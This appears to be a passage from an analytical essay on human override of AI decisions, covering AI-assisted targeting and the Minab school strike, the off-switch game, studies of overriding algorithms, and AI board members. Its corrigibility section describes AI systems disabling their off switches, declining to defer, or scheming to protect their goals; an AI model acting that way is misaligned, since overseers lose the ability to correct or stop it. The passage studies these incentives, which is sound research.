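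The Israeli army denies this account. It said in 2024 that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The army had earlier said that the Gospel produces a recommendation for an analyst, and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. Such a match could result from excellent recommendations or from analysts copying them.

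The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. A database that combines intelligence sources could still produce the ratings the officers described, and analysts could routinely spend 20 seconds on a target despite a rule requiring independent examination. The officers were anonymous, but there were six of them and they described the practice in detail. The army has not published records of how long its analysts took or how many targets they rejected, which would be the best evidence either way.

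### What Maven does

The American equivalent grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to NDTV's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. It can suggest targets, rank them and match them to weapons. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon used the system to identify top-priority targets in the war. In this role Maven is a decision-support system, since people still approve the strikes.

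Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved since then, and a system that is worse than an analyst at recognising a lorry can still be useful for searching thousands of images.

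There is also no good evidence that Maven has spared civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased when American forces began using AI for targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. This doesn't show that the software caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

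### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Public evidence strongly suggests the missiles were American. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, Iranian state media showed Tomahawk fragments from the site, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have such missiles, according to ProPublica. A preliminary American assessment also found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted in a report by Michigan Public (2026).

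The building was openly a school. It stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post analyzed satellite images and found that the school's separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible from 2017 (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

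Sources disagree about how many people died. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that the attack killed at least 175 people, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which checked lists of the dead and matched some names to body bags and coffins.

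Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. They say that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the building as an IRGC facility.

An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

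The New York Times reported that targeting officials used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the satellite evidence, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. Either the image was older than reported, or people looked at it and didn't recognise what it showed. A newer image would have fixed the first problem, but people might still have failed to recognise the school.

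CNN's sources say that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, citing "expediency" as the reason (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, so the software may have warned the commanders.

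Bloomberg's sources describe a different failure, in which some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answers that neither the data nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence is its responsibility, and that nothing shows its software failed. If the sources are right, these staff made an omission error by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

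Both reports could be true of different people. Staff relied too much on a machine if they took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean there was no problem, while commanders who dismissed the alerts had the opposite fault. The difference affects blame, because a commander who has read that her data are old knows that she is taking a risk, even if she doesn't know that a particular building is a school.

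### Who approved the strike?

No published evidence shows that software chose to attack the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, has said AI helps his staff process information quickly while humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Cooper was describing procedure in general. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision in this case, but the inquiry's findings were still unpublished.

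Even if a human did approve the strike, the approval may have been a formality. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a military lawyer reviewing the target from the DIA's classification would not have discovered the mistake. Extra reviewers would not have helped if they all relied only on the same wrong entry. The article also raises the possibility that Maven "laundered" an old error by giving it a false air of analytical confidence, but doesn't claim to know that this happened.

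One approval may also have covered several missiles. Just Security reports three strikes on the compound, while Bloomberg reports two. Just Security also reports that after the first impact the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. It is still unknown whether anyone could have reassessed the target or diverted the later missiles in time.

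### Ordinary human error or an unworkable pace?

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that the strike resulted from a familiar kind of human error. The former officials and others he interviewed said the compound was probably on a target list that people had built over decades. They believed analysts had either missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school or failed to enter what they found in the database. Albergotti added that AI would have been less likely to make this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

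In 1999, long before Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map. The Minab entry also passed several reviews in years when reviewers were under no time pressure. More time for each target would not have helped reviewers who used it to reread the same record.

The opposing view is that the campaign moved too fast for people to catch such errors. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven had cut hours of work to minutes. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". But he also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

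An organisation that set aside enough people could probably have managed 1,000 targets. Checking each for an hour would take 1,000 hours, which 42 analysts could complete in two days of 12-hour shifts. But according to Bloomberg's sources, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and CENTCOM's team from ten people to one. Working the same shifts, ten specialists would have had 14 minutes for each target, and the one who remained would have had 86 seconds. Officials said no such specialist reviewed the school, and the rules didn't require it.

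CENTCOM also had an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to justify for targets planned in advance, especially in a war the attacker chose to start.

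Human error seems to explain how the school got onto the list. If CNN's sources are right that commanders skipped warnings to save time, the pace and the staffing cuts plausibly explain why it stayed there. Albergotti's article couldn't consider those reports or Bloomberg's investigation, which came out later. AI's contribution is less certain. Bloomberg's sources say Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, but an older system with the same data could have done so too.

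Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to Bloomberg. This might have helped, but flags are useful only if somebody has the time and authority to act on them, and CNN's account suggests that commanders chose to bypass warnings they already had. The change could also encourage the same omission error as before, because staff who know that Maven checks for outdated data have more reason to trust data it doesn't flag.

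### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March under an officer from outside CENTCOM. He submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, according to Cohen. By early July nobody had asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources call the lack of a request damage control, and say leaders remembered that a DIA review had contradicted President Trump's claims about earlier strikes on Iran. But a US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA review, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years.

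In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, though the Pentagon still described it as ongoing. The House committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing the investigation, so the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by keeping the investigation open. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the report's release.

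The UN mission, without waiting for the Pentagon, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Just Security had earlier considered a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic.

On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to committee, which effectively killed them, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. One of the articles cited the attack on the school. NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026) reports that Hegseth said that day he stood behind every operation for which his critics wanted to impeach him. By early December, a month after the 3 November elections, there was still no public sign that the Pentagon had released its findings or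 disciplined anyone for the strike. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have promised their own investigations of Hegseth's Pentagon.

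## When human override improves a decision

Another reviewer could have saved the school in Minab only by knowing something that the target record lacked. In general, an override improves decisions if the person is right often enough when she disagrees with the machine. A simple model from AI research shows how often the person must be right, and studies of managers, judges and call screeners show how well people do in practice.

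### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a human and a machine that has an off switch. The machine is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, is uncertain. *U* is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. The machine moves first and has three options:

- act at once and bypass the human, which yields *U*;
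- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (*U*) or switch the machine off (0).

The designers built the machine to get the best expected result for the human, but they couldn't write down exactly what she wants, so it has only a probability distribution over *U*. In the basic version of the game, the human knows *U* and never makes a mistake.

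Deferring to such a human is never worse than deciding without her. On its own, the machine does best by acting if the average value of *U* is positive and switching off otherwise, which yields the larger of E[*U*] and 0. If it defers, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, which yields max(*U*, 0). Because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0 for every value of *U*, its average, E[max(*U*, 0)], is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0.

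Deferring is strictly better than acting at once or switching off if the action might help but might also harm, because it avoids the harm in the bad cases without giving up the benefit in the good ones. The human's answer is in effect free information about whether *U* is positive, which can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

Suppose logistics software proposes sending a supply convoy down a shorter road. The shortcut is worth +10 if the road is clear (probability 0.8) and −30 if it is mined (probability 0.2). Sending the convoy without review is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If a faultless officer reviews the proposal, the convoy goes only when the road is clear, and the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

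### Adding human error

Real officers make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whatever the state of the road, the value of deferring to her is

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 30 × *e* = 8 − 14*e*

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 43%, so she can be wrong in two cases out of five and still improve the decision. But if waiting for her lowers the value by 3, to 5 − 14*e*, perhaps because the troops are short of ammunition, the limit drops to 3/14, or about 21%. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar version of the game, with a fixed probability that the human acts rationally.

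Her two kinds of mistake don't cost the same, so one error rate can hide a lot:

| Officer | Clear roads she refuses | Mined roads she approves | Average value | If waiting costs 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faultless | 0% | 0% | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 20% | 20% | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Very cautious | 50% | 0% | 4 | 1 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 2 | −1 |
| Refuses one in 11 without looking | 9% | 91% | 1.8 | −1.2 |

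The cautious officer doubles the value of the software's proposals when waiting carries no penalty, even though she turns down half of the good routes. An officer who approves everything adds nothing, and if the penalty for waiting is 3, leaving the convoy in the depot would be better than asking for her approval. Random refusals are even worse, because they stop the convoy more often on clear roads than on mined ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that if the human's choice doesn't depend on *U*, deferring to her is worth no more than the better of acting and switching off.

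They also consider a more realistic kind of error, in which the human mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. If the machine's distribution over *U* is normal, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π′*(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, *π′* is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she goes against the machine's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the machine is less certain and when the human's choices follow the value of the action more closely. It is worth less when she often contradicts a guess that strongly favoured one option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler has no idea,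 so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

An army can use this arithmetic without building a machine that reasons about its own off switch. The people who write its procedures must decide which proposals need approval, and that decision depends on the same quantities: how uncertain the software is, how often the reviewer approves bad proposals and rejects good ones, and how much harm a delay would cause.

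### Why certainty removes the reason to defer

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Soares and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015 because a machine that pursues almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. A switched-off drone can't deliver its parcel, so a drone whose only goal was delivery would do better by disabling the switch, even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself. Some recent AI systems have sometimes gone beyond their instructions, so the concern is no longer purely theoretical.

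Soares and colleagues tried to adjust the machine's goal so that it would lose nothing by being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best made the machine indifferent, with no reason to disable the switch or to preserve it. The off-switch game gives the machine a reason to preserve the switch, but only while it is uncertain about *U*. If the software is certain that the shortcut is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), which is the same if the officer never errs and lower otherwise.

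Overconfidence has much the same effect. Suppose the software wrongly puts the chance of mines at 1% instead of 20%. It would then calculate the value of acting as 9.6 and the value of deferring as 9.9 − 10.2*e*, so it would defer only to an officer who errs less than about 3% of the time. It would not defer to an officer who errs 10% of the time, even though the true value of deferring to her is 6.6, against 2 for acting.

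Making a machine uncertain about everything is not a good way to get it to accept human override. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on what each side can find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine has another way to learn the value of the action, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine can have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human when each has information the other lacks. For example, a plant's control system may order an evacuation because it has detected a gas leak that doesn't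 yet show on the operator's screen. Cancelling the evacuation would be rational given what she knows, but it would be a mistake. This is a serious limitation for military systems, which armies often buy because they detect things sooner than people do.

Deference doesn't have to rest on uncertainty, however. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proposal by Nayebi that ranks the machine's objectives in strict order. If allowing a shutdown ranks above completing the task, no amount of success at the task can justify resisting one. This is attractive for weapons because a commander wants a stop command to work even when the software calculates with high confidence that she is wrong. The drawback is that the machine can no longer ignore a stop command from someone unfit to give it, such as a toddler.

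Whether training produces corrigible systems is a separate question that no result has yet settled. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable, so that small departures from it correct themselves. Carlsmith examines the opposite possibility, that training by default produces systems that scheme to protect their goals, and leaves it open.

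### Hiring managers and merchants

The human in the basic game knows the value of the action, but a hiring manager doesn't know how long an applicant will stay, so his disagreement with a test may not carry any information. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

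Workers hired after firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, which mattered because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. But managers often overrode it. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers whose tenures were 6–7% shorter.

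If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something that the test didn't measure, more exceptions should have coincided with better hires. Exceptions didn't noticeably raise output per hour where the firms recorded it, so there is no clear sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher output. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and who started work later. Those rated green stayed about 14% longer than the applicants rated red who were hired ahead of them.

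The study wasn't an experiment, and its data didn't show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been green applicants who turned the job down. But the pattern held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this explanation is less likely. The jobs were also simple and involved no teamwork, so a manager choosing an engineer or a platoon sergeant may well have more useful private information.

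Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. This power lowered profits by nearly 6% overall but raised them for products whose sales were still growing. That roughly fits the private-information theory, because a tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new product, while a merchant may have heard which car models are coming in for repair.

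### Bail judges

The most careful study of overrides is about American bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention using a simple points system based on factors such as age and previous convictions. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

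The law required these judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges who release more people will see more misconduct, so comparing raw rates would be unfair. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

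This is hard to calculate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. When a judge released nearly everyone below some risk score, the researchers could see how that group behaved, and they used the pattern across judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

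The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen at random which cases to override. The 90% figure also appears in the 2025 journal version of the study.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges weren't more experienced than the others and didn't override more or less often. They used the information available to the algorithm in a similar way, but differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious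 violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

Private information can improve or worsen a decision, depending on whether it predicts anything about the case at hand. An officer who refuses a target because her unit bombed the wrong house last week is using information that the software lacks, but that mistake may have nothing to do with the current target.

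Bail decisions are unusually easy to evaluate because the judges had one lawful aim and a measurable result. A commander who overrides targeting software may have other aims, such as protecting an alliance or saving ammunition for the next day, so her decision could be right even if it looks like an error by the software's measure.

### Screeners who caught a faulty score

Overrides look more useful when the machine makes errors that people can detect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave its call screeners a statistical tool that scored the risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's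 approval not to send it for investigation.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong values into the tool, such as zeros where a family had a record. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers could recalculate the scores, so they could see what the screeners had done when a displayed score was wrong.

Screeners sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation and around 30% of the others. The results supported their decisions, since more than half of the underestimated cases they sent for investigation led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others they sent.

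The screeners weren't told about the fault but still corrected for part of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was partly because they heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which contained the correct history even when the tool had read a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might not do as well, for the same reason that operators lose skills they no longer practise.

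Some faults take hardly any expertise to detect. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing software that offered a textbook for $23 million, and other software that priced thousands of products at a penny. Anyone who looked at these prices would have stopped the sales. A firm could catch errors this obvious by setting price limits beforehand instead of having someone review every price, and use its reviewers for mistakes that a limit can't catch.

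### When the human is the better judge

The findings on bail judges and screeners seem to conflict, so a larger set of results is helpful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well humans and the AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

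Vaccaro and colleagues express the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was:

| Which did better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
| --- | --- |
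| The human | +0.46 |
| The AI | −0.54 |

In two tasks from the same research team, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. But people trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

Both tasks left room for improvement. If humans and AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on birds and 88% on reviews. The people identifying birds came close to 95%, apparently because they could tell when to trust themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. Explaining the AI's answers or displaying its confidence made no significant difference on average, although designers often rely on these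 features to make oversight work.

The AI systems used in these experiments are now outdated. Current systems are better at many of the tasks, so human intervention probably lowers accuracy on more of them. But newer systems still need checking, because their wrong answers can mislead people, as they did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. As a system improves, it makes fewer errors, but people may be no better at recognising the ones that remain.

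Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when a few errors are far worse than the rest. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, software makes 40 small errors that each cause 1 unit of harm and one disastrous error that causes 1,000, for a total of 1,040. A human reviewer sometimes overrules good advice, which raises the number of small errors to 60, but she catches the disastrous error half the time. The expected harm falls to 60 + 500 = 560, even though the number of errors rises. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar argument for keeping people in high-stakes decisions. The argument holds only if the reviewer does catch the disasters, and most of their experiments weren't designed to test that.

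### Learning from past overrides

People can't learn when to overrule a machine unless they find out how their overrides turned out. The hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to notice that the people they hired as exceptions left early. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback on their hires, or tying their pay more closely to results, as alternatives to taking the decision away from them.

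Feedback on overrides is often one-sided. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice hears about it if the defendant commits a crime, but never learns whether a defendant he detained would have committed one. An officer who refuses a strike may likewise never find out whether the building was a weapons store. Both will tend to remember and correct for the mistakes they learn about. An army could reduce this problem by having analysts review a sample of refused targets once better intelligence is available.

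Public pressure can change how often people override an algorithm without improving outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient advice increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She thinks the advice may change the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. If a release goes wrong, the judge can point to the algorithm's advice only if it recommended the release. A low override rate may therefore mean that people are afraid to disagree with the algorithm, regardless of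 what they know.

Restricting overrides to the people who are best at them is difficult because those people are hard to identify. Someone whose overrides are right 60% of the time needs about 100 scored overrides before her record can be clearly distinguished from chance, since a success rate measured over 100 overrides varies by about five percentage points either way through chance alone. Angelova and colleagues had around 600 cases per judge on average and still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

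Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at Zalando, a European online shop where algorithms set most prices and managers can change them. Some of the managers' changes improved results and others made them worse. Software could predict which, so the company could keep the good overrides and block the bad ones. Military units rarely have thousands of comparable decisions with known results, but they could build up a record faster by planting errors for operators to catch.

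## Responsibility and override in companies and workplaces

At a company like Zalando, the directors ultimately decide who may overrule the algorithms, and company law generally requires directors to be human. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a "natural person", and so do Germany and Kazakhstan. Britain lets one company sit on another's board, but at least one director must be human.

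The reasons for not letting software serve as a company director are mostly practical. Directors owe their company care and loyalty, and a director who breaches these duties may have to pay damages or, in some countries, lose the right to run companies. She also has to use her own judgment, so she normally can't send a substitute to vote. Software has no money or career to lose and lacks the legal capacity to owe anyone a duty. A company that serves as a director does have assets, and the people behind it may respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

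### What directors may delegate

Directors of Delaware corporations may delegate nearly all operating decisions to officers, who can delegate them to staff or software. The directors can't delegate decisions that the statute reserves for the board, such as approving a merger agreement, or their duty to supervise the decisions they do delegate.

The statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen outside experts. It describes such an expert as a "person", so a director who relies on a model's sales forecast is better protected if a named officer has tested the model and presents the forecast. Under the business judgment rule, courts are slow to second-guess an informed decision that turns out badly, but the rule doesn't help directors who made no decision because nobody told them what the software was doing.

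### The duty to monitor

Directors who fail to supervise can be liable under a line of Delaware cases that began in 1996 with Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings breaches of the law to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court later described two ways to fail:

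- The directors never set up any system for reporting or control.
- They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings.

In both cases a claimant must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Most such claims fail. One claim that survived an attempt to dismiss it concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products killed three people in a listeria outbreak. Its board had no process for hearing about food safety, the most important legal risk in its business.

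Boeing's case is closer to the problem of software that makes operating decisions. Software on its 737 MAX pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware court let the shareholders' main claims go ahead because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee on aircraft safety and no regular way to learn of safety problems. The directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing because the directors owe their duty of oversight to the company, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

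Suppose a delivery company's software closes 2,000 couriers' accounts a year. The directors should get regular figures on how many accounts were closed, how many closures staff reversed and how many a court found unlawful, because labour and data protection law are central to the business. They would not be expected to read the individual files. They could face a claim if they never asked for such a report, or if they read about 50 unlawful closures and did nothing. If the software only wasted money on advertising, there would probably be no claim, because Delaware courts have been reluctant to apply directors' duty of oversight to ordinary business risks. They dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, over a huge cyberattack, partly because the company had broken no law.

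This standard is more lenient than the Rome Statute's for military commanders, who can go to prison because they *should* have known of their troops' crimes. A board that carelessly installed a weak reporting system, but acted in good faith, is not liable. But in 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty to officers, in a case against the former head of human resources at McDonald's. The person who runs a company's dismissal software is often such an officer, and usually learns of its faults long before the board does.

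### AI systems with a seat on the board

The best-documented AI director sits on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) announced that SKAI, a neural network, had become a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. SKAI joined on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven remaining meetings that year, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report. The fund's head of digitalisation told reporters in January 2026 that SKAI writes an opinion on each agenda item and then votes. Like the other members, it had voted in favour of almost everything, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026).

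SKAI's vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna probably has no legal force. Kazakhstan's financial regulator has said that only a natural person may be a director of a joint-stock company, regardless of who owns the shares, and that an independent director must bear personal responsibility and exercise professional judgment. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes this reply, which an association of minority shareholders published. The fund had argued that a special law lets the government, its only shareholder, elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, answers that this law determines who elects the directors but not who is eligible, so the general rule still applies.

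SKAI's vote also raises practical problems. Directors in Kazakhstan may not delegate their functions, but somebody has to upload SKAI's documents and perhaps sign its ballot when the board votes by post, which Ospanov points out could count as delegation. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by post. Ospanov advises investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part. That risk is small when the human directors agree, because the result is the same without SKAI's vote. But if seven human directors split four to three and SKAI joined the minority, the vote would be tied, and whoever configured the software might in effect have had a vote without a director's duties.

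The fund has since described SKAI more modestly. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its sustainability report, still lists SKAI as one of eight members, but all four directors it lists as independent are human. A draft listing document for Kazakhstan's state railway on the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site, HKEXnews, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis".

Other companies have given AI systems titles that carry even less power. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company made a system called Aiden Insight a board observer, which can offer analysis but not vote. The Chinese games company NetDragon announced in 2022 that a program called Tang Yu would be the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. American law generally treats a program, including one that runs a shop, as a tool of whoever uses it. A program's acts can still bind the company that uses it, as happened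 with Air Canada's chatbot.

Humans can also give software practical power without giving it a legal seat on a board. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, drew press coverage for an "AI board member" called VITAL. VITAL was not legally a board member, but the human directors reportedly agreed not to invest in a company unless its analysis supported the investment. The directors remained answerable for every investment and for their decision to follow that rule.

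### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Far more software has power over workers than over boards. In an OECD survey, 90% of American managers had at least one algorithmic management tool in place, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

In the EU, the oldest protection still in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Losing a job clearly qualifies. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side of the story and contest the decision.

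An employer could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve every automated decision. EU guidelines, which Zwenneblog (2022) summarises in lecture slides, therefore reject symbolic human involvement. They require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA didn't have to.

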